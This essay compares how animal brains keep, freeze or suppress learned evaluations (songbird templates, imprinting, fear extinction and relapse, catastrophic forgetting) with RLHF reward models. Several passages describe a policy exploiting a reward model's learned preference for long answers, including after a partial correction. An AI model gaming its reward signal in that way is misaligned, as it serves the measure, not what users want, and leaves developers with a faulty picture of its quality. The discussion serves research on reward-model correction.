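| System | Is the correcting signal independent of the policy? | Does it cover current behaviour? | Does it continue after deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Yes, a program checks answers or runs tests | Yes, in mathematics and coding | No |
| Kimi K2's critic | Yes on checkable tasks; elsewhere the model judges itself against written criteria | Only on checkable tasks | No |
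| VARL | Yes, the examples exist before training | Partly; the policy's outputs are new but the examples are not | No |
| SHIFT | Yes, real videos serve as the reference | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| APO | Only partly, since new human labels don't arrive at every step | Yes, the reward model adapts to the policy's answers | No |
| Retraining on user behaviour (hypothetical) | Partly, because the policy can influence users | Yes | Yes |

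Retraining on user behaviour is the only arrangement here that would continue after release, but its signal is one of the easiest for a policy to influence. Of the tested methods, PRIME comes closest to the child's situation at the bakery. Its reward model makes a prediction about an answer, and an independent mark then corrects that prediction, whatever the policy has just learned to write.

PRIME still lacks two important features of lifelong correction. Its reward model stops updating when training ends, so it can't learn from mistakes that first appear in use. It also has only one kind of ground truth, whether an answer is right, whereas the child's body supplies separate signals for sweetness, pain, warmth and much else. A coding assistant could address the first problem by running tests on the code it writes for users and sending the results back to its evaluator. But those results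 wouldn't correct the evaluator's judgments of whether the code was easy to read or was what the user wanted.

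## Are some of the brain's learned evaluators also frozen?

PRIME's reward model stops learning when training ends, and an evaluator in the songbird brain seems to mostly stop learning early in life. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father. He then practises for about two months, using the memory to judge his own attempts, even if he never hears the tutor again. So brains don't keep correcting every evaluator for life, although this one is less fixed than a frozen reward model.

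### A memorised song as the standard

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, give the usual timetable for song learning. A male finch has typically memorised his tutor's song by 35 days old. He starts to babble at about 30 days, sings recognisable but variable syllables from about 40, and settles on his adult song at around 90.

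White-crowned sparrows hear adult song in spring and don't start singing until autumn, whereas in zebra finches memorising and practising overlap. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2024) describes early experiments on sparrows in the months between hearing and singing. Birds kept in isolation during those months still developed normal songs, but birds deafened during them did not. A memory several months old can therefore serve as the standard for a sparrow's song, as long as he can hear himself.

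Birds that never hear a tutor still sing, but their songs are abnormal, with a limited variety of fairly simple syllables. The genome apparently supplies a rough model of song, and the tutor supplies the details. No innate signal, like the tongue's response to sugar, could indicate whether a finch has sung his own father's third syllable correctly.

### Dopamine and wrong notes

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) tested whether dopamine neurons signal mistakes in a bird's own song. They recorded from the midbrains of 26 singing finches. On about 44% of renditions, chosen at random, they played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over one syllable, so that it sounded to the bird as if he had sung it wrong.

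Of the 125 recorded neurons, 17 responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by an average of 75%, starting about 58 milliseconds after the snippet began. When the snippet didn't come, the same neurons fired 77% faster at the moment it would have come. The researchers could confirm that 14 of the 125 neurons send signals to Area X, a region that finches need for learning song, and 13 of those 14 responded to the distortion.

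The birds seem to have learned to expect some distortion. If they had compared each syllable only with the memorised song, or template, an ordinary clean syllable should not have counted as a pleasant surprise. To test this, the researchers distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20% of the time in ten birds. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.51 from the first syllable and 0.80 from the second, so clean renditions should produce errors of +0.49 and +0.20. The neurons' firing rose by 67% and 22%. Distorted renditions should produce errors of −0.51 and −0.80, but firing fell by similar amounts, 59% and 63%. Dopamine neurons often distinguish poorly between small and large disappointments.

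The birds therefore appear to use two evaluators. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes the template as the bird's ultimate goal and distinguishes it from a predicted quality that changes with recent practice. The template resembles a frozen reward model, and the prediction resembles PPO's critic.

Another possible explanation is that the birds disliked the snippets. But when a bird wasn't singing, the neurons responded no differently to clean and distorted recordings of his own song. *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* (2022) still considers it hard to separate the two explanations in such experiments, because bursts of white noise seem to startle singing birds. Noise isn't always unpleasant to them, though, since it can attract a bird to a perch when he isn't singing.

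Gadagkar and colleagues studied adult birds that had already learned their songs. Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in Area X in six young males as they learned theirs, between the ages of 61 and 100 days. For each of 25 syllables, they checked whether each rendition was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than the previous 11 had been on average. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song also tended to change in the direction associated with more dopamine.

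This experiment only recorded dopamine, but earlier ones had activated the same pathway during high-pitched renditions and caused birds to raise their pitch. A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured closeness to each bird's own adult song, not his father's. But they found higher dopamine when a bird sang an element of the tutor's syllable that he was just starting to adopt, which suggests the tutor's song was at least part of the standard.

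The evaluator's location is less certain. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) identified a candidate in an auditory area that connects to the dopamine neurons. Damage to it impaired song learning, and its neurons responded to disruptive sounds only while the bird was singing.

*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes how such an area could learn to detect mistakes. A simulated network learns to cancel the sound of the tutor's song, using signals that mark each moment in the song. An accurate copy then produces little activity, and a wrong note produces more because the network hasn't learned to cancel it. Memorising the song and building the evaluator would be the same process. The network's error signal was good enough to train a simple program to reproduce adult songs.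 These results come from a simulation in a preprint, though one version of the network matched recordings from adult finches fairly well.

### How close is this to RLHF?

Song learning in finches follows much the same order as training against a frozen reward model. The evaluator learns from examples, the examples stop, and the bird then spends weeks learning to produce song that the evaluator rates highly. Kasdin and colleagues separated young finches from their parents at about 47 days of age, so no tutor was present during any of the practice they recorded.

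However, a finch has a much narrower target than a chatbot. Suppose his father's syllable lasts 100 milliseconds. Stretching a 60-millisecond attempt to 100 improves the match, but stretching it to 200 makes it worse. The reward model that added points for longer cooking answers had no such limit. Practice also moves the finch's song towards the example his evaluator learned from, whereas RLHF often moves the policy away from the answers that people labelled. This probably explains much of why a finch can train against an old memory without developing an error like the chatbot's overlong answers.

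In standard RLHF, developers can prevent policy training from changing the reward model. The finch's template, however, is in the same brain as the circuits that learn to sing, and nothing separates them as clearly. Yazaki-Sugiyama suggests that a memory of the tutor's song guides learning in young birds, and that a memory of the bird's own song may take over in adults. In young finches, some neurons that respond to the tutor's song connect to HVC, a region that controls singing, but this connection disappears in adults. Killing these neurons disrupts learning in young birds but not in adults. If the memory of his own song does take over, the adult finch's standard comes partly from his own performance, including any mistakes he never corrected.

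Adult finches clearly retain some standard for their song. Researchers can make an adult finch shift the pitch of a syllable by playing an unpleasant sound whenever he sings it too high or too low, but the pitch returns to its old level once the sound stops. The memory of a tutor's song isn't entirely fixed in youth, though, since finches can learn from one tutor and then another.

A finch also stops learning his song at roughly the same age however well he has matched his tutor. Developers who stop training early try to choose a good point, but the finch seems to stop because of his age, not because of a new check of his song.

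### A chick's first attachment

Filial imprinting gives a newly hatched bird an evaluator for companions. As McCabe (2019) explains in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, a chick learns the features of a conspicuous object just by being near it, then approaches that object and avoids unfamiliar ones. The object is usually its mother, but it can be a coloured ball. Chicks also have an innate preference for heads and faces, which is broad enough that a stuffed polecat attracts them.

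Later experience can reverse the attachment. In one experiment, chicks imprinted on a green or blue ball, then spent a long time with a ball of the other colour and came to prefer it. Another experiment also reversed chicks' preferences, but after three days alone they preferred the first object again. They might have forgotten both objects and returned to an innate favourite, so Johan Bolhuis and Patrick Bateson used two very different objects in both orders. The chicks' preference for whichever object came first eventually returned.

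The strength of the attachment also depends on the object. In one experiment in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021), chicks spent 14 hours with a blue or green object on their first day, then two days with a new one. In tests over the next three days, every chick that had started with blue still preferred it. Of those that had started with green, 13% still preferred green, 50% preferred the new object and the rest had no preference.

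Imprinting helps to end its own *sensitive period*, the time of life when animals imprint readily. Once a chick prefers its mother, it avoids strangers and so learns little about them. McCabe points out that this avoidance doesn't prove the chick can no longer learn, because prolonged exposure can still imprint it on an object it used to avoid.

Changes in the brain also matter. Researchers have altered several of them in chicks, mostly by intervening in or around the IMM, a forebrain region that stores what the chick has learned about the object.

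| Intervention | Effect on imprinting |
|---|---|
| Giving T3, a thyroid hormone whose level peaks around hatching | Extended the sensitive period by several days and made it easier to imprint on a second object |
| Blocking the enzyme that produces T3 | Prevented imprinting |
| Changing the activity of two types of receptor for GABA, an inhibitory chemical messenger | Suggested that GABA-B activity is necessary for imprinting and that GABA-A activity suppresses it |
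| Blocking NMDA receptors, which help connections between neurons change, on the day of hatching | Let chicks imprint on a model fowl on day 8, when untreated chicks could not |
| Disturbing chicks every 30 minutes during the six hours after training | Left no sign of imprinting a day after training began; the same disturbance six hours later did no such harm |

These results suggest that imprinting raises T3, which then helps the chick learn more, so the hormone doesn't simply close the period. The NMDA result may be narrower than it looks, because the chicks' innate liking for fowl-like objects could have contributed to it.

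Finches that hear no adult song can memorise one until later than usual, but they still start singing at the usual age. Memorising and practising therefore seem to follow separate schedules. The loss of the connection to HVC may help to end song learning, but it isn't yet clear whether restoring the connection would let an adult learn a new song.

### Fast and slow values in monkeys

An evaluator can also resist change without losing the ability to learn. Kim and Hikosaka (2013), in *Neurons in the primate caudate nucleus encode reward values of visual objects*, studied two ends of the caudate nucleus, a curved structure deep in the brain that receives dopamine. In monkeys, neurons at the front end tracked values that had changed recently, while neurons in the tail represented values that had stayed the same for a long time. Temporarily shutting down either end disrupted only the choices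 that depended on the kind of value its neurons represented.

*Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail* (Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka, 2014) describes the two tasks. In the first, a monkey looked at one of two abstract patterns, and looking at only one of them earned a drink. After 30 to 40 trials, the patterns swapped values without warning. In the second, each pattern kept its value for days or months. A daily session had eight patterns with 20 trials each, and the three monkeys eventually learned 272, 456 and 608 patterns. Even when looking at the good patterns no longer earned a drink, the monkeys kept choosing them over the bad ones.

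The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how a slow learner could ignore the swaps yet still learn. Suppose a pattern worth 1 becomes worth 0 and appears 17 times before the next swap. With a learning rate (α) of 0.2, its learned value falls to 0.02, but with an α of 0.01, it falls only to 0.84. The slow learner would eventually give both patterns a value of around 0.5. For the same learner, a pattern that always earned a drink would reach 0.63 after five daily sessions and keep rising.

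The caudate may not work this way, since its head and tail could also receive different teaching signals. Kim and colleagues traced the connections in two monkeys and found that largely separate groups of dopamine neurons supply the two ends. This makes separate signals possible, but anatomy alone can't show what the signals contain.

### When freezing pays

An evaluator that learns slowly or has stopped learning works best when its target stays the same. A chick's mother looks much the same from week to week, so a chick that kept adjusting to every passing hen would find her harder to recognise. In the bakery example, a very slow evaluator would help the child ignore one bad batch of buns, but it would also keep her expecting sugar long after the new owner switched to salted rolls.

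Collecting new evidence can also be dangerous. A chick could test its attachment by approaching every large animal to see which ones cared for it, but it might approach a predator such as a polecat. *Why and how the early-life environment affects development of coping behaviours* (2018) predicts that imprinting is especially relevant where early mistakes are harmful, and notes that it works even when information is scarce or available only briefly. A sparrow that hears adults sing in spring and sings in autumn has to retain what he learned, because he may have no adult to learn from by then. For similar reasons, an AI system might do better to pause its updates when no person is present than to learn from a misleading substitute.

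RLHF meets some of these conditions, since human labels are expensive and many preferences change slowly. But a frozen evaluator must also stay accurate on whatever new behaviour learning produces, and the finch has an advantage here that reward models usually lack.

Brains combine evaluators that keep learning with others that largely stop or change very slowly. A finch that no longer revises his song template can still learn from taste that a familiar seed has gone bad. In standard RLHF, by contrast, one frozen reward model may score everything the policy writes, from recipes to condolence letters.

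## Does correction erase the old evaluation or only suppress it?

An evaluator that keeps learning may still retain what it learned before a correction. In the simplest form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, correction erases the old prediction, so after enough salted rolls the child is no different from one who never ate a sweet bun there. Gershman and colleagues reject this account because extinguished responses can return even if the cue and the outcome never occur together again. Part of the old prediction must therefore have survived.

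### How extinguished responses return

The oldest evidence comes from a lecture demonstration that Pavlov describes in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927). A dog had learned to expect food when it heard a metronome. Pavlov sounded the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without feeding the dog, and counted the drops of saliva. On the last of these trials, the dog produced 3 drops, the first after 13 seconds. When he sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog produced 6 drops, the first after 5 seconds. Psychologists call this return of the response over time *spontaneous recovery*.

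Pavlov concluded that extinction inhibits a reflex without destroying it. He ruled out fatigue of the salivary glands as the cause, because they keep up a full flow throughout an experiment as long as food follows the cue. He also found that extinction can continue after the response has disappeared, since the reflex took longer to recover if he kept repeating the cue. This is hard to explain with a rule that learns only from prediction errors, because an animal that expects no food and gets none has made no error.

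Extinguished fear can take days to return. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, describe an experiment in which rats learned to fear a tone paired with shocks, then heard it without shocks until they stopped freezing. Separate groups heard the tone again after delays of up to 14 days, and the longer the delay, the more they froze. Lebron (2004) reports that freezing eventually returned to its original level. Quirk (2002), who ran the experiment, also concluded in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting* that the memory of extinction outlasts the return of fear. If so, the rats had kept both the fear memory and the extinction memory.

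A response can also return because the animal has left the place where the response was extinguished. This is called *renewal*. *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*, by Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues, describes the classic demonstration, a 1983 experiment by Mark Bouton and King. Rats learned in one box, A, that a tone predicted a shock. One group then went through extinction in A, another in a different but equally familiar box, B, and a third had no extinction. The first two groups lost their fear at the same rate. Back in A, the rats that had extinction in B were as afraid on the first trial as those that had none, while the rats that had extinction in A showed very little fear.

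Researchers label such experiments with three letters, for the places of learning, extinction and testing. Bouton and King used an ABA design. In an ABC design, testing happens in a third place. In an AAB design, learning and extinction happen in one place and testing in another. Fear can return in all three designs, so leaving the place where extinction happened can be enough to bring it back, even if the animal doesn't return to where it was shocked. Renewal is weakest in AAB designs, and some experiments don't show it.

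In *reinstatement*, an extinguished response returns after the outcome occurs without the cue. Pavlov could speed up a reflex's recovery by giving the dog food or acid alone, and after mild extinction a single dose often restored it completely. In a standard demonstration, which Milad and Quirk (2011) credit to Rescorla and Heth in 1975, a rat that has stopped fearing a tone fears it again after a few shocks with no tone. According to Paskewitz and colleagues, the shocks have a larger effect if they are given where the animal will be tested. Milad and Quirk add that animals relearn an extinguished association unusually quickly, which also suggests that they never lost all of it.

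### What counts as a context

The contexts in rat experiments are usually boxes that differ in smell, flooring and lighting. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested whether something much smaller could have the same effect. Seven pigeons moved freely around a plus-shaped arena 3.5 metres across. Each arm had its own coloured lighting and a large shape on a monitor.

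In each session, a pigeon learned which of two new symbols on a touchscreen earned a food pellet. This touchscreen was in one arm of the apparatus, and the symbols appeared on a white background. The bird then moved to a touchscreen in another arm, where the background was coloured and the same symbol earned nothing, and it soon stopped pecking that symbol. For the test, the researchers restored either the first arm or the white background, but not both. The birds pecked the symbol, which still earned nothing, an average of 14.2 times when the white background was restored and 7.0 times when they returned to the first arm.

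In a second experiment, the coloured background appeared only while the bird was starting a trial, and the screen was white by the time it chose a symbol. Changing the background back no longer revived the response. Peschken and colleagues conclude that animals learn which stimuli act as a context, partly from how closely they coincide with the choice and its result. But all seven birds did this experiment second, and renewal had already been shrinking from session to session, so repetition may explain some of the difference.

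If this is right, the child at the bakery might tie her disappointment to the new owner's striped awning rather than to the street or the town. She could then expect sugar again when she visits on a day the awning isn't out.

### A second memory that needs its context

Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the first association intact and adds an inhibitory one. The cue activates the old association anywhere, but the new one only in the context where the animal learned it. Nothing opposes the old prediction in other contexts. Bouton treats the passage of time as another change of context, which makes spontaneous recovery a kind of renewal.

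Nelson and colleagues point out that whatever an animal learns second about a cue tends to depend on context, even when the second lesson is that something will happen, so this dependence isn't specific to inhibition. On this view, the animal treats the first lesson as a general rule and later ones as exceptions tied to the context where it learned them.

Gershman and colleagues object that such accounts don't specify what makes up a context or when a new one begins. In their own model, the animal infers hidden situations, called latent causes, from what it observes and keeps a separate prediction for each. When a prediction fails, the animal can either revise it or conclude that the situation has changed.

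Suppose a rat has learned to expect a shock after a tone, with a prediction of 0.9, and the shocks then stop. A tone passes without a shock 10% of the time in the old situation and 90% of the time in a possible new one. The rat initially treats the old situation as 20 times as likely as the new one, because of the model's assumption that animals prefer to explain events with a few persistent causes. Each missing shock multiplies the odds of the new situation by nine. The model scales the correction of the old prediction by the probability that the old situation still holds. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2 and, for simplicity, keeps the 10% and 90% fixed.

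| Missing shocks | Probability of the old situation | Old prediction, latent-cause model | Prediction, Rescorla–Wagner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.74 | 0.46 |

After ten trials without the shock, the Rescorla–Wagner prediction would fall to 0.10, but the old prediction in the latent-cause model would still be 0.74. In the latent-cause model, the rat would have stopped freezing because it inferred that it was in a different situation. Anything that convinced it that the old situation had returned would bring back most of the fear.

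Time has this effect in the model because each past event has a weight proportional to one divided by its age. Suppose a rat had shocks on Monday and an equal number of extinction trials on Tuesday. On Wednesday the shocks are two days old and the extinction trials one day old, so the old situation has a weight of ½ and the new one a weight of 1, which gives the old situation 33% of the total. Ten days after extinction, the weights are 1/11 and 1/10, and the old situation's share is 48%. That share can approach half but never pass it, so the model predicts that recovery is always incomplete. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few reports of apparently complete recovery contradict this. Lebron's description of Quirk's rats seems to be another such report, and Pavlov claimed that well-established reflexes always regained their full strength.

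The model is better at explaining Pavlov's other observation, that extinction continues to deepen after the response has gone. In the model, each further trial without an outcome adds weight to the new situation, even if the animal no longer makes errors.

### Keeping the old rule and adding the room

Paskewitz and colleagues think researchers gave up on the Rescorla–Wagner rule too soon. The rule predicts complete unlearning only if the animal ignores its surroundings, and Rescorla and Wagner's original paper included the surroundings. In the revised version, the tone and the room each have a weight. The animal's prediction is the sum of the weights of everything present, and a negative total counts as zero.

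Suppose learning in room A leaves the tone with a weight of 0.8 and the room with 0.2. Room B starts at zero, so the prediction there is 0.8 when the tone first plays. Each time the tone plays without a shock, the weights of the tone and room B fall by the same amount, until the tone is at 0.4 and room B is at −0.4. The two weights then sum to zero, so there is no prediction error and learning stops. Room B has become a safety signal, which lets the tone keep half of its association with the shock. The same arithmetic gives a prediction for each design, leaving aside what the animal learns between tones.

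| Learning, extinction, test | Weights at the test | Predicted fear |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | Tone 0.3, room A −0.3 | 0 |
| A, B, A | Tone 0.4, room A 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A, B, C | Tone 0.4, room C 0 | 0.4 |
| A, A, B | Tone 0.3, room B 0 | 0.3 |

AAB renewal is weakest in the model, as it is in experiments, though the difference was small in the simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues. Shocks without the tone raise the room's weight, which produces reinstatement, but only in that room.

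To explain spontaneous recovery, they also assume that negative weights fade with time and positive ones don't. In one of their simulations, a negative weight loses 0.2% of its size at each step. At that rate, room B's weight of −0.4 would shrink to about −0.05 after 1,000 steps, and the tone would then produce a fear of 0.35 there. In room C, which never became a safety signal, the fear would stay at 0.4. Waiting should therefore bring fear back mainly in the place where extinction happened. Bouton's account does not obviously lead to the same prediction, and in 2022 they knew of no experiment that had tested it.

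An earlier experiment with rats provides independent evidence for the fading. A safety signal reduced the fear of a danger signal less after 35 days than after one day, although the danger signal alone was as frightening as before.

The evidence on whether the extinction room becomes a safety signal is less clear. Bouton and King also taught their rats to fear a light, then extinguished that fear in box B. Rats that had already lost their fear of the tone in B should have stopped fearing the light sooner than the others if B had become a safety signal, but they didn't. Nelson and colleagues reached the same conclusion with people who played a video game set in several galaxies, where coloured sensors warned of attacks. Paskewitz and colleagues cite another experiment that did find the effect, and argue that the effect appears only under certain conditions.

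Another experiment is harder for the simple version to explain. Animals lost their fear of one cue in one room and of a second cue in another. The fear returned when the researchers presented each cue in the other room, even though both rooms should have been equally safe. Paskewitz and colleagues can reproduce this result by giving each combination of cue and room its own weight. This change brings their model close to Bouton's, in which inhibition also depends on the cue and the place together.

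### How the brain holds fear back

*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) describes the circuit that most researchers accept. In the amygdala, the lateral nucleus combines information about the tone and the shock and relays it to the central nucleus, which signals the hypothalamus and brainstem to produce freezing and raise blood pressure. After extinction, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, inhibits this response. Whether it does so depends partly on information about context from the hippocampus.

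Much of the evidence for this account comes from studies of brain damage. Lebron reports that rats without a working ventromedial prefrontal cortex learned to stop freezing as quickly as normal rats during extinction, but couldn't recall what they had learned the next day. If extinction had removed the association from the amygdala, damage to a different region shouldn't have brought the fear back. Lebron also cites one study with conflicting results.

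*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 242 studies that met its criteria. It did not pool their results, because nearly every study had added some manipulation of its own. Many of the brain-imaging studies implicated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people met an extinguished cue again, usually a day later, but others implicated different regions or none. Patients differed from healthy people mainly in studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, while results for anxiety were mixed.

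These findings matter for exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear without coming to harm. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a patient who loses her fear of public speaking in a therapist's office, but the fear returns at work. Practising in several places helps, and the revised Rescorla–Wagner model may explain why. In the worked example, extinction in room B lowered the tone's associative strength from 0.8 to 0.4. In a new room, the remaining 0.4 produces fear and a new prediction error, which lowers the strength to 0.2. Extinction in a third room lowers it to 0.1. Rats that went through extinction in three places did show less renewal than rats that stayed in one.

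### When the old memory may really change

The falling weight in that example is genuine unlearning, so suppression and erasure can occur together. Some procedures seem to produce more erasure relative to suppression.

Drug experiments give the most direct evidence. When rats received a drug to block protein synthesis in the lateral amygdala shortly after a reminder of a learned fear, they later showed much less of that fear. Without the reminder, a delayed injection had no such effect. In medaka fish, the drug removed the fear after a single reminder, but after many reminders it removed the extinction instead, and the fish were highly fearful the next day. The drug apparently disrupted whichever memory was controlling behaviour at the time. Gershman and colleagues, who describe these experiments, caution that researchers dispute how such drugs work and that at least one of them can kill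 cells.

Their model also suggests a way to change an old memory without drugs. Prediction errors of intermediate size should revise the old prediction most, because a very small error changes it only slightly, and a very large one leads the animal to infer that it is in a new situation, which leaves the old prediction nearly unchanged. An experiment on gradual extinction fits this idea. Rats that still received some shocks early in extinction, and fewer as it went on, showed less spontaneous recovery and reinstatement than rats whose shocks stopped abruptly or came late in extinction. Paskewitz and colleagues explain the same result by attention. They suggest that abrupt extinction draws the animal's attention to the room, while gradual extinction keeps it on the tone, so the tone loses more of its weight.

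The best-known behavioural method presents the cue once, waits between ten minutes and an hour, and then begins ordinary extinction. Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that this reduced the return of fear in rats, and Schiller and colleagues reported the same in people in 2010. The result is puzzling, because the first presentation is itself just an extinction trial. In the latent-cause model, a single reminder is too little evidence for a new situation, so the animal takes it as belonging to the old one, and this makes the old prediction open to revision when extinction follows. (Monfils is one of the paper's authors, so the account doesn't come from a disinterested party.)

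Later results have varied. Carpenter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human studies in which the return of fear was, on average, 0.4 standard deviations lower with the method than after ordinary extinction (g = 0.40). If results follow a bell curve, someone who had the reminder would show less return of fear than someone who hadn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the method did nothing. This effect is useful if it holds up, but a method that reliably erased fear memories should do much better. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* offers a reason why laboratories disagree. The reminder has to make the stored memory unstable, and some procedures may fail to do that.

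Researchers have also hoped that starting extinction very soon after learning would erase the memory, on the theory that the brain hasn't finished storing it. Johnson, Escobar and Kimble (2010), in *Long-term maintenance of immediate or delayed extinction*, found that immediate extinction left rats with less spontaneous recovery than delayed extinction, but only when the test came a relatively long time afterwards. The result reversed when the wait was short, so an experiment with a single test could have supported either conclusion.

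For years, researchers reported that fear in infant rats didn't return after extinction, and some proposed that extinction at that age erases the memory. Malik, Park and Kim (2023), in *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*, point out that this work was done mostly on males. When researchers tested both sexes at 18 days old, the males showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery, but the females showed all three, even though both sexes had learned and lost the fear at similar rates. Extinction may erase fear in some infant rats, but it evidently doesn't in all of them.

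Failing to find relapse is weak evidence of erasure. Malik and colleagues also describe middle-aged mice that showed no reinstatement, but these mice still froze more than younger ones when they met the cue after extinction, so their fear had hardly gone away. An animal may also keep a memory that the researchers' tests don't revive.

Keeping the old prediction makes some sense for an animal. A rat that had erased its fear would have to suffer more shocks to relearn it if the danger returned. But the correction may fail the first time the animal enters an unfamiliar place.

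### Could a reward model relapse?

Artificial networks can show renewal without a prefrontal cortex. Peschken and colleagues describe a 2021 simulation in which an agent with a deep network and a memory of past experience learned from raw sensory input by reinforcement learning. Without being told which parts of the input were cues and which were context, it formed separate representations of the different contexts, and its extinguished responses returned when the context changed. However, the agent was a policy learning from reward, so the result may not apply to reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers.

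A reward model could end up in a similar state. Suppose it adds 0.8 points for each extra hundred words, whatever the prompt. Developers notice the problem in cooking answers and collect new comparisons there, in which people show no preference for length. The network can fit these comparisons by lowering its general weight on length or by learning an exception for cooking answers. If both change at the same rate, training stops when the general weight is 0.4 and the exception is −0.4, because the two then cancel in cooking answers.

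| Kind of prompt | Points per extra hundred words before correction | After correction on cooking prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.8 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| Travel | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The reward model's preference for long answers seems to have gone on cooking prompts, but a policy could still exploit it by writing long answers about travel. The exception for cooking prompts resembles Bouton's second memory more closely than it does a room that has become a safety signal. A reward model compares two answers to the same prompt, so any points it gave for the prompt alone would cancel out. Only a weight on the combination of prompt and length can change which answer wins.

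Further training could produce something like reinstatement. Suppose the developers add comparisons about medical advice in which the longer answers are better, and these raise the general weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The reward model would again reward length in cooking answers, adding 0.2 points for each extra hundred words, even though no cooking label had changed. Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart here, because a stored network doesn't change while nobody is training it.

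A real reward model has billions of weights, and a correction need not be spread evenly across them. Experiments would have to determine whether retraining erases a preference or covers it up. The relabeling studies by Wolf and colleagues and by Baldo and colleagues were designed to measure how well a policy does against the retrained reward model instead. Old faults reappeared in Baldo and colleagues' counselling replies. Suppression could explain this, but the corrective examples could also have been too few or too inaccurate to change those preferences.

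The animal experiments suggest more decisive tests. Developers could correct a preference on one kind of prompt and measure it on others, as in an AAB design. They could also compare the number of labels needed to bring the preference back with the number a reward model needs to learn it for the first time. If relearning takes far fewer labels, the correction probably left part of the old preference in place.

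Correction in more than one context, which helps frightened rats, would also work in the worked example. If the corrective comparisons came from travel prompts as well as cooking prompts, an exception for cooking would no longer fit them all. The general weight would have to fall to zero, and the exception would disappear with it.

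## Why can updating an evaluator destroy what it knew?

When the developers corrected their reward model's preference for long cooking answers, its preference for long travel answers halved as a side effect. That helps if people dislike padding on every subject, but if they want long answers about travel, the correction has made a correct evaluation worse. *Catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains only on new data, can do much more damage.

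Suppose the child at the bakery has an evaluator with two weights, one for the smell of bread and one for a blue door, and she scores a place by adding the weights of the features it has. Bakery A has both features, written (1, 1), and its sweet buns are worth 1. If both weights start at zero and have the same learning rate, each reaches 0.5, and A's score is 1.

She then spends the summer near bakery B, which has the smell but no blue door, so its features are written (1, 0). Its bread makes her ill, an outcome worth −1. Visits to B can change only the weight for the smell, which falls from 0.5 to −1. B's score is now correct, but A's score has become −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so she now expects to dislike bakery A even though it hasn't changed.

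Her evaluator could have scored both bakeries correctly. With weights of −1 for the smell and 2 for the door, A scores 1 and B scores −1. She would reach these weights if she alternated between the bakeries. The table starts from the end of the summer and assumes, for simplicity, that each visit fully corrects that bakery's score. In each round, she visits A and then B.

| Rounds | Smell | Blue door | A's score (should be 1) | B's score (should be −1) |
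|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.63 | 0.63 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.81 | 0.81 | −1 |

The damage comes from what the two bakeries share. With a learning rate α, one visit to B changes A's score by

change in A's score = α × (error at B) × (overlap of A and B)

The overlap is the sum of the products of the two bakeries' values for each feature, which here is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. With α at 0.2, the child's first bad loaf produces an error of −1.5 and lowers A's score from 1 to 0.7. If the bakeries shared no features, the overlap would be zero and A's score would not change. But the child would then have to learn about every new bakery from scratch, because overlap also lets her expect good things from a bakery she has never visited. For small updates, a deep network follows roughly the same rule, with overlap measured between the directions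 in which each example pushes the network's weights.

This damage can also be hard to repair. The child now expects to dislike A, so she may never go back and try a bun that would change her mind. Relabeling has the same problem with answers that a reward model underrates, so it may not restore a good evaluation that the model has forgotten.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it "catastrophic interference". *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) still calls it a persistent obstacle, although larger models and more pretraining data make networks more resistant to it.

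### Does sleep mix the old with the new?

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain avoids this problem by using two learners. The hippocampus learns quickly from single events, while the cortex learns slowly from many repetitions, some of which the hippocampus supplies by replaying past events during sleep. The child's hippocampus could store the bad loaf at once. If it then replayed memories of both bakeries at night, the slow weights in her cortex could approach (−1, 2) as though she had been alternating between the bakeries all summer, whereas replaying only bakery B would repeat the damage.

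*Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* describes a similar two-stage account, in which a memory depends on the hippocampus at first and increasingly on the cortex later. Replay happens mainly in slow-wave sleep, around brief bursts of fast hippocampal activity called ripples. This account is about memory for facts and events, so applying it to learned evaluators is an extrapolation.

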